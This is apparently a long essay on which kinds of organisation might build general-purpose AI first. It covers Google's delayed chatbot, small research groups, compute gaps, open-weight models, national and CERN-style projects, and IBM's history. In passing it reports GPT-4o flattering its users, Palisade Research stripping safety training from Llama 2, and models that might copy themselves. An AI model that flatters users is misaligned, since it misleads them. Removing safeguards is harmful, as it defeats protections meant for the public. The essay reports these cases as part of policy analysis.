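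Brin told a Stanford audience in December 2025 that Google "for sure messed up" by investing too little after the transformer paper and not taking the work seriously enough. Search Engine Land's *Sergey Brin* quotes him as adding that Google was "too scared to bring it to people" because chatbots "say dumb things", and that "OpenAI ran with it".

Sundar Pichai said in a podcast interview that Google chose not to release its chatbot first because the system wasn't reliable enough, according to Free Press Journal's *Google Created ChatGPT-Like Tech First But Held Back, Says Sundar Pichai* (2026). LatestLY's *Sundar Pichai Defends Google's AI Strategy, Says Product Safety Prioritised Over Speed* reports that he also said the internal models had received too little training from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the developer adjusts the model towards the ones they prefer.

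Brin and Pichai agree that Google was cautious, but only Brin treats the low investment as a mistake. Pichai, who ran Google throughout, has more reason to defend the delay. He was also less sure of it in March 2023, when he said of ChatGPT, "Obviously, you always wish you had done it," in an interview quoted by The New York Times' *Google C.E.O. Sundar Pichai on the A.I. Moment*.

Soon after ChatGPT appeared, employees at a Google company meeting asked whether Google was losing its edge to less cautious start-ups. Pichai and Jeff Dean, who led Google's AI division, replied that mistakes by a Google chatbot could damage trust in the company's other products, according to Gizmodo, which cites CNBC. A start-up had no such products to protect. The executives' reply is better evidence than anyone's memory several years later. It shows that fear for the brand was a real reason at the time, although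 that fear doesn't explain the underinvestment that Brin admits.

None of these accounts says that Google held back to protect its search profits. In 2023 Pichai denied that chatbots threatened search and said they made the opportunity bigger. Fortune (2023) questioned this, because Google already had 93 percent of the search market and could hardly gain more. Microsoft's Bing had less than 3 percent, so it had "nothing to lose and everything to gain". Microsoft soon rebuilt Bing around OpenAI's technology. Microsoft was as large and established as Google but earned comparatively little from search, so the replacement effect can explain why it moved faster, while size can't.

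Google changed course in December 2022, when someone in management (not Pichai, by his account) declared a "code red" and told employees to move time and resources to AI. The company then rushed out a chatbot called Bard, and Fortune (2023) described the launch as bungled. Casey Newton said on the podcast *Google CEO Sundar Pichai on AI, Bard and ChatGPT* (2023) that the first reviews "were not amazing". In terms of the worked example, ChatGPT raised p to almost 1 within weeks, and Google began to spend like a firm with 110 at stake instead of 50.

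But pre-emption means acting before the rival succeeds. A firm watching for threats should have responded in 2020, when OpenAI released GPT-3, a language model that could write fluent essays and simple computer code. Google waited until OpenAI had a hit product, which looks more like imitation. Its wealth didn't help it pre-empt a rival it had underestimated.

Google survived being late to chatbots. OpenAI had no exclusive right to them, so Google could build its own. Pichai argued in Bloomberg's *Google's Sundar Pichai Lays Out His AI Roadmap* (2024) that Google hadn't been first in search or email either. Even Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has said that Google could have smashed his company if Google had taken it seriously in 2023, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Sergey Brin admits Google fumbled developing AI after seminal transformer paper* (2025).

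Google also had founders who could push the company to change. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, told Fortune (2026) that Sergey Brin had been "in the weeds, programming" and that Larry Page was helping with strategy. He said their return helped secure the resources to train very large models. Page and Brin together hold most of Alphabet's shareholder votes, so they can more easily put a long-term project ahead of quarterly profits.

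Google's delay is therefore good evidence that a specialised lab can be first with a new kind of product. It is weaker evidence about general-purpose AI, because the delay depended on Google not taking OpenAI seriously, and Google now does. But Google had time to recover only because ChatGPT did not rapidly improve itself. If the first general-purpose system could do so, as Yudkowsky expected, even a short delay might leave Google unable to catch up.

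### What Tallinn and Amodei expected in 2011

On 10 May 2011, Holden Karnofsky, Jaan Tallinn and Dario Amodei discussed by phone whether the Singularity Institute (SIAI) deserved donations. Karnofsky had co-founded GiveWell, which evaluates charities. Tallinn, one of the engineers who built Skype, thought highly of SIAI. Amodei was then a biophysicist and now runs Anthropic. Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011) published an edited paraphrase of the conversation.

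Amodei suggested that Google, Facebook or a similar company might produce insights within a few years that changed everyone's view of intelligent systems, and that these might make SIAI's work irrelevant. Tallinn thought such companies were unlikely to do this, "with the possible exception of Google which actually is working on AGI". He considered neuroscientists and start-ups founded to build AGI more likely sources of such insights.

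They were discussing who might make SIAI's research obsolete, which is not quite the question of who would build general-purpose AI first. On that narrower question, Tallinn and Amodei both did well. DeepMind, in which Tallinn was an early investor, was a start-up of the kind he had in mind, and its co-founder Hassabis had trained as a neuroscientist. But Google's own researchers developed the transformer, as Amodei's guess would suggest, and a start-up turned it into ChatGPT.

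Amodei still expected a lot from Google two years later. In October 2013 he discussed MIRI's plans with Yudkowsky and others, a conversation transcribed in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2014). He imagined someone building a visual system about as good as the human brain's, perhaps within 10 or 20 years, and said that "probably in practice it will be Google". He later worked at Google, moved to OpenAI, and left to co-found Anthropic in 2021. His career suggests that he came to see more promise in specialised labs, at least as places to pursue his own aims.

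### The hope that a very small group could do it alone

Some people at SIAI had hoped that a group much smaller than a company would build general-purpose AI. Yudkowsky thought writing the code for an AI would be easy compared with knowing which code to write. If that was right, a handful of exceptional thinkers could beat thousands of ordinary engineers. When someone suggested recruiting from Google, Intel and IBM, he replied that their staff weren't nearly good enough, and that he wanted winners of mathematics and programming olympiads and people of similar talent.

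Safety was another reason to work alone. In the 2013 conversation, Yudkowsky described the mission as "just go do it", since he didn't expect the rest of civilisation to solve the problem. He had little hope of making another project's AI safe by handing over results late in its work, because he thought the builders would need to have cared about safety from the beginning. He said the work didn't have to happen "in MIRI's basement", but he was looking for researchers to do it rather than people to influence another project.

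A critic in an online discussion argued that Google was still the more likely to succeed. The critic estimated its chance of success by multiplying the chance that it would try, the chance that it could assemble the right team, and the chance that the team would succeed. Suppose Google had only a 10 percent chance of trying, but was 20 times as likely as the small group to succeed if it did. It would then be twice as likely to succeed overall, even if the small group was certain to try. Someone replied that hardly anyone at Google regarded general-purpose AI as an immediate problem, so the chance that it would try was very low. If Brin's account is right, that was still a reasonable description of how Google treated language models in 2017.

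Karnofsky also told Tallinn that a small team with unusual insight into intelligence ought to be able to produce something useful along the way, such as better speech recognition or translation. The profits would help the team, and the attempt would test whether its ideas worked. Tallinn answered that he cared about the final result, though he agreed that selling products was an obvious tactic for a start-up. Specialised labs such as OpenAI and Anthropic have since done much as Karnofsky suggested, selling access to each generation of models and using some of the money to build the next.

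The hope that a tiny group could build general-purpose AI first depended on theory being the main obstacle. Karnofsky doubted SIAI but shared part of this view. In emails after the call, he argued that people would probably have to understand general intelligence before they could build it. A program could learn chess by trial and error because programmers can simulate chess perfectly, but nobody could simulate the whole world for it to practise in.

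Language models avoided this obstacle. A model learns by predicting the next word in an enormous amount of text, and each prediction can be checked against the text, so nobody needs to simulate the world or write down a theory of intelligence. When OpenAI moved from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-3 in 2020, it kept nearly the same design and made the model more than a hundred times larger. GPT-3 could do many tasks from a few examples, without further training. Amodei was one of the OpenAI researchers who worked out the scaling laws for these models.

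Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's director, had come closer to predicting this outcome in 2013. He said the fastest route to AGI was probably "some massive kluge of machine learning" and narrower programs, built quite differently from a system designed for safety. That approach favors whoever can pay for the most compute, and a few brilliant people without funding can't build AGI that way.

Scaling doesn't rule out a method that needs fewer resources. The human brain runs on about 20 watts, so a system far more efficient than today's data centres is physically possible, and a small group might discover how to build one. But the group would have to find the method before richer developers succeeded without it, and then keep it secret long enough to use it.

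OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015, but in 2019 it created a profit-making arm because it needed far more money for computing than it could raise from donors. Microsoft invested $1 billion that year. By the time OpenAI beat Google to a popular chatbot, it was relying on Microsoft, another established firm, for money and computers.

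## Universities, open projects and governments

Like OpenAI in its nonprofit years, universities and volunteer projects can't raise enough money for frontier computing. A large state could, since it can raise more than any company, but no government has publicly committed that much to building general-purpose AI itself. As long as leading depends on compute, only a government among these candidates has a realistic chance of being first. A university would need a discovery that made compute matter much less. People keep proposing all of them anyway, mainly because they hope a builder without shareholders would be more careful.

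### Who trains the notable models

Epoch AI keeps a database of notable models, which its staff choose for advancing the state of the art, for historical significance or for high citation rates. The *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly survey from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, uses the database to sort the 95 notable models of 2025 by maker.

| Maker | Notable models in 2025 | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
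| Companies | 87 | 91.6% |
| Companies and universities together | 5 | 5.3% |
| Universities alone | 1 | 1.1% |
| Others | 2 | 2.1% |

The database doesn't include every model, and choosing entries by hand leaves room for bias. But a model can qualify by being widely cited, which doesn't require an expensive computer, so the method isn't obviously unfair to universities. Universities do a little better over a longer period. Since 2014, Tsinghua University in Beijing and Stanford have each produced 26 notable models and Carnegie Mellon has produced 25, compared with 191 from Google.

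Some university work reaches the frontier through a company. Epoch AI lists Tsinghua as a co-developer of GLM-4.5 and GLM-4.6, two strong Chinese models of 2025, alongside Z.ai, a company that grew out of a Tsinghua laboratory. Hibbard predicted this division of labour in 2003.

### The compute gap

A common rule of thumb for the arithmetic needed to train a language model is

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens,

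where the parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model and the tokens are the words and word fragments it learns from. BLOOM, which more than a thousand volunteer researchers built on a French public supercomputer and released in 2022, has 176 billion parameters and learned from about 366 billion tokens. That comes to about 4×10^23 operations, slightly more than OpenAI had used for GPT-3 two years earlier. So for a moment a public project was only two years behind. Eight months later OpenAI released GPT-4, for which Epoch AI estimates more than fifty times BLOOM's compute. Grok 4, xAI's model of July 2025, used about 1,300 times as much.

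Public projects have grown too. In September 2025 two Swiss universities and the country's supercomputing centre released Apertus, a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens. By the same rule, it took about 6×10^24 operations, sixteen times BLOOM's total and about an eightieth of Grok 4's. Kimi K2.5, which the Chinese company Moonshot released four months later, took about as many and was far more capable. Compute for the main training run therefore explains only part of the gap between public and company models. Moonshot had a more efficient design and put more work into further training on mathematics and programming after the model had learned from text. A company can keep a large permanent staff for this work, while a university consortium has to assemble a team using grants.

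The best case for a small public builder is OLMo, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, a Seattle nonprofit that publishes its training data and code along with the models. Stanford HAI reports that OLMo 3.1 Think 32B matches Grok 4 on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer parameters because its developers cleaned and selected the training data carefully. This is an achievement in efficiency, but Grok 4 was five months old when OLMo 3.1 was released and no longer near the front. On the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score, Grok 4 scores 147, while OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released in the same month as OLMo 3.1, scores 154.

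Several governments now lend computing time to researchers. The United States began a pilot of its National AI Research Resource in 2024, and Britain opened Isambard-AI, a supercomputer at Bristol with 5,448 Nvidia chips of roughly the H100 class, in 2025. Stanford HAI puts the world's AI computing capacity at 17.1 million H100-equivalents, so Isambard-AI has about one part in three thousand. A large training run might use 40 percent of an H100's 10^15 operations per second. To repeat Grok 4's training, Isambard-AI would need

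5×10^26 / (5,448 × 10^15 × 0.4) ≈ 2.3×10^8 seconds,

or about seven years with no other users. Its purpose is to serve many research projects at once, so nobody will give it over to one model for seven years, or even for one.

### What became of the small projects

General-purpose AI once looked like a field of many small efforts. *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Baum, 2017) was the first attempt to list every active project, and it found 45 in 30 countries. *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum, 2020) found 72 in 37 countries. Both surveys were done for the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a think tank. Most of the increase came from better search methods, which identified 70 projects that had been active in 2017. Of those, 57 were still active in 2020.

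About half of the 72 projects were in companies, and universities came second. Nine had visible military connections, mostly through basic research, and there was no large government project among them. Fitzgerald and colleagues worked from published information, mainly in English, so they could have missed a secret project or a Chinese one. They also found many groups that claimed to be working on general-purpose AI but showed no other sign of it, and counted those separately.

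The four largest projects by number of staff were DeepMind, OpenAI, Blue Brain and the Human Brain Project. The last two were publicly funded projects in Lausanne that aimed to simulate the brain. The Human Brain Project ended in 2023 after ten years and about €600 million, mostly from the European Union, and Blue Brain closed at the end of 2024. Both brain projects produced useful tools for neuroscientists, but neither came close to a general-purpose system, while DeepMind and OpenAI went on to lead the field.

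Staff counts made the four look comparable but did not show their spending on compute, which turned out to matter. OpenAI had just published GPT-3 when Fitzgerald and colleagues began collecting most of their data in June 2020. They concluded that the field had changed little since 2017, which was true of the number and type of projects. But OpenAI had begun to improve its models by spending much more on compute, and the others could not follow. Alphabet bought Vicarious, one of the better-funded start-ups on the list, in 2022. Others continue but don't train frontier models, including OpenCog, the open-source project led by Ben Goertzel (who took part in the 2003 argument).

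A small open project might still come from behind if all developers publish their results, according to *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, a 2017 analysis by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom. If every developer keeps its results secret, the winner has to make all the necessary discoveries itself, which strongly favours large groups. Suppose five discoveries are needed, and a large lab has an 80 percent chance of making each one while a small group has a 40 percent chance. The large lab is then 32 times as likely to make all five. If everyone publishes and only the last discovery remains, the large lab is only twice as likely to make it.

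But this holds only if the last step to general-purpose AI is an idea and developers already have enough hardware to use it. If the last step is a bigger computer, publishing every algorithm helps whoever owns the most chips. Bostrom thought in 2017 that nobody could say whether ideas or hardware would be the bottleneck. Since then, hardware has looked like the more likely bottleneck, though that could change.

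### Why the strong open models come from companies

A volunteer who wants to build on a strong model usually starts with an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone may download and run. Nearly all the best ones come from companies: DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai and Alibaba in China, and Google and OpenAI in the United States. Developers released the training code as open source for only 4 of the 95 notable models of 2025 and withheld it for 80, so outsiders can run and adapt most open models but can't rebuild them.

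Companies give models away for business reasons, several of which Bostrom described before open-weight models were common. A firm may own something that becomes more valuable when the free product spreads. For example, a software company may give away a program and sell support for it, and Alibaba rents out computers on which people run its Qwen models. Openness also attracts researchers, who like to show their work to future employers.

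A company may stop releasing its models' weights when its business reasons for doing so change. Alibaba published the weights of several Qwen models but offered Qwen3-Max and Qwen 3.6 Plus only through its own servers. Meta, whose Llama models had made open weights popular, did the same with Muse Spark in April 2026. An open project that relies on such releases can't count on getting the next one, and it is unlikely to reach general-purpose AI before the company whose model it builds on.

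### How far open models trail

Epoch AI estimates that the best open-weight models were four months behind the best closed ones, on average, between 1 January and 28 May 2026. For each day, its researchers took the open model with the highest ECI score and calculated the lag as the time since the last date on which no closed model was clearly better.

The estimated lag depends a lot on what counts as "clearly better". An ECI score is an estimate, so Epoch AI recalculated the scores many times from random resamples of the benchmark results, and treated the open model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5 percent of the resamples. For example, Moonshot released Kimi K2.6 on 20 April 2026 with a score of 151.6. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 the previous November, so on the scores alone Kimi was at least five months behind. If the two-point difference could plausibly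 be noise, the resampling rule counts the models as level and the lag shrinks. When Epoch AI required the open model to have the higher score outright, the average lag rose from four months to six.

Even six months may understate the gap. Open models tend to do worse on benchmarks whose questions are secret, probably because their developers train harder towards the public ones. In one comparison across 17 benchmarks, open models were eight to ten months behind on private tests and four to six months behind on public ones. Some of that difference may come from faulty setups at the companies that host open models for testing, which can lower scores. The leading labs also hold back some of their best models, so outsiders can't include them in the comparison.

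The lag also varies by subject. As of October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page puts open models six to seven months behind in hacking ability and about seven months behind at working out furniture assembly from photographs. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, by the programmer yaroslavvb (2026), uses a different index and finds that GLM-5.2 matched a closed model from only 3.4 months earlier. GLM-5.2 still scored nine points below the best closed model at the time.

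These figures suggest a lag of roughly four to ten months, depending on the task. Epoch AI had earlier found an average lag of three months for 2023 to 2025, so there is no sign that open models are closing the gap. The lag is short enough to worry a leader that wants to pause. But open developers, like DeepSeek with R1, benefit from following others, and they would lose that advantage if they took the lead.

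### A Manhattan Project for AI

A government that wanted to build general-purpose AI first could afford to. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, cost about $2 billion at the time, or over $30 billion in today's money. Meta alone invested about that much between July and September 2026. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to develop general-purpose AI.

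Supporters of a government project argue that a state, unlike a company, can speed up permits for power stations, guard a laboratory as it guards nuclear weapons, and merge competing domestic labs so that they stop racing each other. A merged project might have a long enough lead over foreign rivals to spend time on safety. A government also has a non-commercial reason to build general-purpose AI, since it could provide a decisive military advantage.

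The same military advantage is the main argument against the idea. If a government declared a national project, every other power would conclude that the technology was worth racing for, and a rival that expected to lose might sabotage the project or start its own. Concentrating the technology in one government would also let whoever held office choose its aims, including wrong ones in the sense of the 2003 argument. A national project might also be impractical, because governments pay less than AI companies and buy equipment slowly, and the people who know how to train frontier models already have jobs.

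So far, governments have mostly paid companies to develop AI. Quartz, citing Stanford's AI Index, reports that Chinese government guidance funds, which invest public money in chosen industries, have put an estimated $184 billion into AI firms since 2000. The four largest American spenders invested more than that in a single quarter of 2026. A government could also wait and take over a lab that was close to success. Bostrom notes that this would be easier if labs were open about what their systems could do, since officials would know when to act, and harder if the underlying science and code were already public. After a takeover, people would argue about whether the state or the lab had been first, as they might about Google and DeepMind.

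### A CERN for AI

Others want governments to build general-purpose AI together, on the model of CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva that twelve European states founded in 1954. A shared project would give developers less reason to race. Bostrom argues that the more developers expect to share in the benefits even if they lose the race, the less they gain by putting speed before safety. A joint laboratory whose members all own the result would be an unusually firm promise to share. With fewer separate projects, governments would also find it easier to agree on limits.

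CERN shows how hard an international AI project would be. Its annual budget equals roughly three days of Google's current capital spending. Its members approved the Large Hadron Collider, its largest machine, in 1994, and it first ran in 2008. The fourteen-year wait did little harm because no company was building a rival collider. AI companies already have paying customers and better machines than any public laboratory. An international project would have to outspend them, or its members would have to restrict them by law. A state that hopes its own companies will win has little reason to agree to such restrictions.

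The comparison with CERN also tends to obscure a conflict about secrecy. CERN's founding convention requires it to publish its results and keep out of military work. An AI laboratory with the same rules would publish its methods to everyone, including people who would use them carelessly. A secret international laboratory could avoid this, but its members would have to trust each other with military technology, which CERN's members never had to do.

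In February 2025 the European Commission announced a more modest plan, a €20 billion fund for AI "gigafactories" with around 100,000 advanced chips each. Its president compared the plan to CERN. On the assumptions used above for Isambard-AI, one such site could repeat Grok 4's training in under five months, which would bring public hardware close to the frontier of 2025. But the plan is to rent out the computers to companies and researchers, so the Commission would help others build AI rather than build it itself.

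### Publishing the science

Whether any of these builders would be safer depends heavily on how much they publish, because openness can help with one of two problems and make the other worse. Bostrom calls these the "control problem" and the "political problem", and they correspond roughly to failed control and wrong aims in the 2003 argument.

Publishing scientific ideas lets more people use them and saves researchers from repeating each other's work. It could also reduce investment, because a firm earns less from an idea that everyone has. Bostrom still thinks that a single developer's decision to publish more probably speeds up progress, but he is unsure whether this is good in the long run. Safety researchers already publish most of their work, so they would gain less from a general move towards openness than other AI researchers, and faster progress would leave them less time to finish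 their work. He considers this effect fairly weak.

He worries more about close competition. If everyone knows the same methods, the leader is only slightly ahead and can't afford to stop. Suppose that making a finished system safe takes six more months of work. A developer with a year's lead can do the work and still be first, while one with a month's lead has to choose between safety and winning. The same happens if the safe version of a system runs a hundred times slower than the unsafe one. (One formal model gives the opposite result when publication is complete, because nobody can then get ahead at all.)

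Defenders of openness reply that science published years before general-purpose AI is built would have spread by then anyway. Bostrom accepts this, and suggests that a project might publish early and become secretive later. But a project that can close whenever it likes has not credibly promised to share anything, and such a promise is one of the main attractions of openness.

Events have followed that pattern quite closely. Google published the transformer, and OpenAI made openness part of its identity, but both have since stopped disclosing the size and training data of their main models. Stanford HAI finds that the most capable models are now the least transparent.

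### Releasing code and weights

Bostrom wrote about source code because in 2017 that was the main thing a developer could give away. He expected that if everyone had the same code, differences in computing power and data would decide who was ahead. A model's weights contain the result of both, so someone who downloads them gets the benefit of a training run that may have cost tens of millions of dollars. His concern about close competition therefore applies more strongly to weights than to code.

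He also worried about the number of competitors. If many developers are near the frontier, at least one will probably be willing to go ahead without safeguards. If each had an independent 10 percent chance of being that reckless, the chance of at least one reckless developer would be 27 percent in a group of three and 88 percent in a group of twenty.

The usual argument for releasing weights is that it helps prevent the concentration of power. When he co-founded OpenAI, Elon Musk argued that the best defence against misuse of AI was to give it to as many people as possible. In *Clopen AI*, a comparison of different kinds of openness, Krakovna (2016) also calls the fear of concentrated power justified. Bostrom agrees that openness makes it less likely that a small group will keep the benefits for itself, but he argues that spreading a technology widely is dangerous if attack is easier than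 defence. If anyone could easily make a destructive microbe and nobody could easily stop it, each additional person able to make one would add to the danger.

Some people also hope that many AI systems would keep each other in check, so that a single failure of control would do limited damage. Bostrom notes that competition among modern humans did nothing to protect the other human species that lived alongside them. Systems copied from the same open model may also share a flaw and fail together. This objection matters more now that open weights let thousands of developers adapt a few base models.

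### Sharing safety methods

Bostrom is much less torn about sharing safety techniques. He calls it "unambiguously good", provided it doesn't reveal too much else. He also gives a reason why outsiders may help safety research more than other research. A developer soon finds out if its system is less capable than it believed, because the system fails at its tasks, but the developer can believe for much longer that a dangerous system is safe. Outsiders with no stake in the product are more likely to notice the danger, and they have less reason to work on improving the product instead.

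The proviso is harder to satisfy than it looks. Training from human feedback came partly from researchers who wanted AI to follow human intentions. OpenAI then used this published safety method to turn GPT-3.5 into ChatGPT, which made language models a commercial success and intensified the race. Publishing details of how a system fails can also help attackers. In a 2020 paper summarised by GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe argue that AI research should not copy computer security's disclosure habits. Disclosing a software flaw often helps defenders because they can fix it, but researchers can't assume the same of AI, where a fix may not exist.

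Open weights help outside safety researchers, who can examine a model's internal workings and alter it to see what changes. Few companies allow this with closed models. With OLMo, researchers can also search the training data for the source of a bad answer. A developer could give selected researchers the same access without releasing anything to the public, and Bostrom favours that kind of partial openness. But the developer would then be choosing its own examiners, and may not include the most critical ones.

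### Weights that nobody can recall

A company that runs its model on its own computers can withdraw an update after releasing it. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the updated model flattered its users. A developer that had released the same update as open weights could have published a corrected version, but every existing copy would have kept working.

In 2023 Meta offered the weights of its first LLaMA model to approved researchers. Within about a week somebody had posted them on a file-sharing network, and Meta had no way to get them back. Safety training doesn't solve this problem, because anyone with the weights can remove it by training the model further. Later that year Palisade Research, a nonprofit, did this to a version of Llama 2 for less than $200.

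If open models follow closed ones by six months, the public can gain experience with a similar system and companies can repair their software before the open version arrives. The delay helps with problems that people can find and fix in that time. But closed models run behind filters, and their owners can ban users who misuse them, so experience with these models is a poor test of what people will do with a model that lacks those safeguards.

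The danger also depends on how capable the model is. An open model that writes mediocre essays can do little harm that other tools can't, but a mistake with one that could design a weapon or copy itself onto other computers might be permanent. I think this is the strongest objection to an open project for general-purpose AI, because its makers couldn't undo the release, whatever they later learned about the system.

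### Who could stop the work

A public builder should be more patient because it isn't competing for profit. A university doesn't lose customers by testing for another year, and its researchers are freer to publish embarrassing results. But researchers compete to publish first, and governments compete for military advantage, so public builders still face pressure to move quickly.

Fitzgerald and colleagues found that most of the 72 projects in their 2020 survey did no visible work on safety, and that academic projects had done particularly little. The projects that engaged with safety included several companies that said they wanted to benefit humanity. Many of the academic projects that ignored it had funding from military research agencies. This is weak evidence about what universities would do with a powerful system, since a company has a reason to advertise its concern and a professor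 with a small program may reasonably see nothing to fear. Still, it is a reason not to assume that researchers without a product will attend to safety on their own.

University labs seldom have the security or release controls that a dangerous model would need. Students and visitors come and go, researchers advance by publishing, and usually nobody is responsible for deciding whether a model should be released. Laws that apply only to the largest developers may not cover these labs. But a university can run a secure site if a government pays for it. The University of California managed Los Alamos, the Manhattan Project's weapons laboratory, for more than sixty years.

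Outside scrutiny is easier to arrange at a public laboratory. Before the Large Hadron Collider started, some people feared that its collisions might create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. CERN published a safety assessment in 2008 and asked a committee of outside scientists to review it. Nearly everyone who wrote the assessment worked at CERN, so it was not fully independent, but anyone could check its argument. CERN could also point to cosmic rays, which have been producing more energetic collisions for billions of years without destroying anything. AI developers have no comparable natural record for general-purpose AI.

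If a review did find a danger, an open project might be unable to act on it, because anyone with the code and weights can continue after the founders stop. A government can end its own project with one decision, but one participant in an online discussion of who should win an AI race doubted that it would do so in time. He argued that the winner must be able to stop just short of a dangerous system, and that American universities and government agencies can't, because the distant committees that control them lack the expertise to see the danger. He preferred DeepMind because its leader might at least understand the choice.

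The Manhattan Project gives his doubt some support. Its scientists had joined largely because they feared that Germany would build a bomb first. By the end of 1944 it was clear that Germany would not, and Joseph Rotblat, a physicist at Los Alamos, resigned. He is the only scientist known to have left the project for reasons of conscience. The others carried on and tested the first bomb in July 1945, two months after Germany surrendered.

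## IBM as a test of both views

Unlike a university, IBM could pay for large AI projects decades before today's leading AI companies existed. By the late 1950s it sold most of the computers in the United States and employed several of the first people to work on AI. IBM is now far behind the leading AI companies, so its resources were not enough to keep it among the leaders.

### Checkers and geometry

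Nathaniel Rochester, the main designer of IBM's first scientific computer, the 701, was one of four people who proposed the 1956 Dartmouth College workshop that launched AI as a field. According to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999), a history of American computing research, IBM then welcomed the workshop's organiser, John McCarthy, to its laboratories and "looked like a good bet to pursue artificial intelligence research vigorously". Rochester also supervised projects on checkers, chess and geometry.

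Arthur Samuel's checkers program looked several moves ahead and gave each position it reached a score,

score = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + wₙfₙ,

where each f measures a feature of the board, such as who has more pieces, and each w sets how much that feature counts. The program adjusted the weights itself. Suppose it scored the current position at 4, but the best line of play led to a position that it scored at 7. The second figure takes account of the opponent's replies, so 4 was probably too low, and the program changed its weights to bring the two scores closer together. Samuel could leave it playing against a copy of itself, and it eventually played better than he did. American Scientist's *The Manifest Destiny of Artificial Intelligence* counts it among AI's earliest successes.

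Herbert Gelernter, a young physicist, wrote a program that proved theorems in school geometry by working backwards. To show that two angles were equal, it might look for congruent triangles that contained them, then try to prove that those triangles were congruent, and continue until it reached facts that the user had supplied. Most such chains fail, so the program checked each intermediate claim against a diagram, stored as coordinates, and dropped any that were false there. Gelernter also developed a new programming language for the project, according to *Human Ambivalence Toward AI*, an essay from National Chengchi University in Taiwan.

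Neither program was close to general-purpose AI. Samuel chose his program's features himself, and Gelernter's program could do only geometry. But Samuel's method of learning from later estimates also works for other problems. In 1992 Gerald Tesauro, also at IBM, used a more advanced version of it in TD-Gammon, a neural network that taught itself backgammon. TD-Gammon won 19 of 38 games at a World Cup event, according to IBM's *The games that helped AI evolve*. DeepMind cited it in 2013 when presenting its Atari program.

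In the 1970s, IBM's speech researchers also built models that predicted each word from the words before it, to help choose between transcriptions that sounded alike. OpenAI later trained GPT-3 on essentially the same task, using a neural network and far more text. IBM therefore had early forms of two ideas that other companies turned into leading AI systems.

### The retreat around 1960

The best-known account of IBM's retreat from AI comes from Pamela McCorduck's 1979 history, *Machines Who Think*, which NCCU quotes. Stockholders demanded that IBM's president, T. J. Watson, explain why the company was wasting money on games. Sales executives feared that customers would refuse to buy machines that seemed to think, so they campaigned to present the computer as "nothing more than a quick moron". NCCU, citing Daniel Crevier's 1993 history of AI, says that Watson lost patience and the company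 suspended its AI projects.

The National Research Council confirms that IBM lost interest. It describes an internal report from about 1960 whose writers strongly opposed broad support for AI, but adds that work on checkers and chess continued. Samuel stayed at IBM until he retired in 1966, so "suspended" is too strong. There is good evidence that IBM retreated, but the council's account doesn't mention shareholders or customers, so the evidence for the motive comes mainly from McCorduck and Crevier.

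Later versions of the story are less reliable. IT Jungle (2014) claims that orders for the 701 stopped because the Dartmouth workshop frightened customers. That is unlikely, since IBM had already replaced the 701 with the 704. McCorduck (2019), in *This Could Be Important*, recalls Samuel telling her that T. J. Watson Sr. worried about scaring customers. But Watson Sr. died in June 1956, so his son, Thomas Watson Jr., must have been the president whom shareholders challenged over the chess project. Watson Sr. may have welcomed the publicity. After Samuel's death, McCarthy and the computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum wrote that Watson Sr. had correctly predicted that demonstrating the checkers program would raise IBM's share price by 15 points.

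IBM continued its public message after the retreat ended. McCorduck remembers full-page advertisements from about 1981 assuring people that computers were big dumb machines that could never think. Two years later Ralph Gomory, IBM's head of research, told her that the company had no bias against AI. He said it had seen little potential in programs that reason with symbols until a few years earlier, but had done excellent work on robotics and speech recognition. She eventually decided that he was right and that IBM had taken AI seriously despite its advertising.

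IBM could easily have paid for more AI research. In the 1960s MIT's Project MAC, which the Defense Department funded, spent about a third of its $2.3 million annual budget on AI, while IBM's revenue was around $2 billion a year. IBM put about $5 billion into System/360, a family of computers announced in 1964 that made IBM's older machines obsolete. A company so willing to displace its own products is a poor example of the replacement effect, and AI programs would also have given customers another reason to buy IBM's computers. If McCorduck is right, IBM was worried about the reputation of its existing products, as Google later was when it held back its chatbot.

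### Deep Blue and Watson

Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, used the same basic plan as Samuel's checkers program but ran much faster. It had 480 chips designed for chess and could examine about 200 million positions a second. It scored positions on about 8,000 features, and its engineers set most of the weights by hand with advice from grandmasters, so it relied less on learning than Samuel's program had forty years earlier. The project began among students at Carnegie Mellon University, whom IBM hired in 1989. The chips and the chess features were no use for anything else, and IBM retired the machine after the match.

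Watson seemed much more general because it handled ordinary language. In February 2011 it beat two champions of the television quiz *Jeopardy!*. For each clue, it worked out what kind of answer to look for, searched about 200 million stored pages, and collected possible answers, often hundreds. More than a hundred scoring programs then rated each answer, for example by checking whether the dates fitted. Watson combined the ratings using weights learned from thousands of old clues with known answers, and pressed the buzzer if its confidence in the best answer was high enough.

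Watson could answer a clue about a physicist who left the Manhattan Project for reasons of conscience by finding a stored page with Joseph Rotblat's name near similar words. It didn't need to represent why someone might leave. It answered "Toronto" in a round on US cities because its scoring programs gave the category little weight.

IBM chose both contests partly for publicity. KMWorld's *AI* credits IBM's research and marketing staff with the *Jeopardy!* win, and says it created "an instant global brand". A televised contest needs fixed rules and answers that a judge can check, and IBM's engineers built each system around them.

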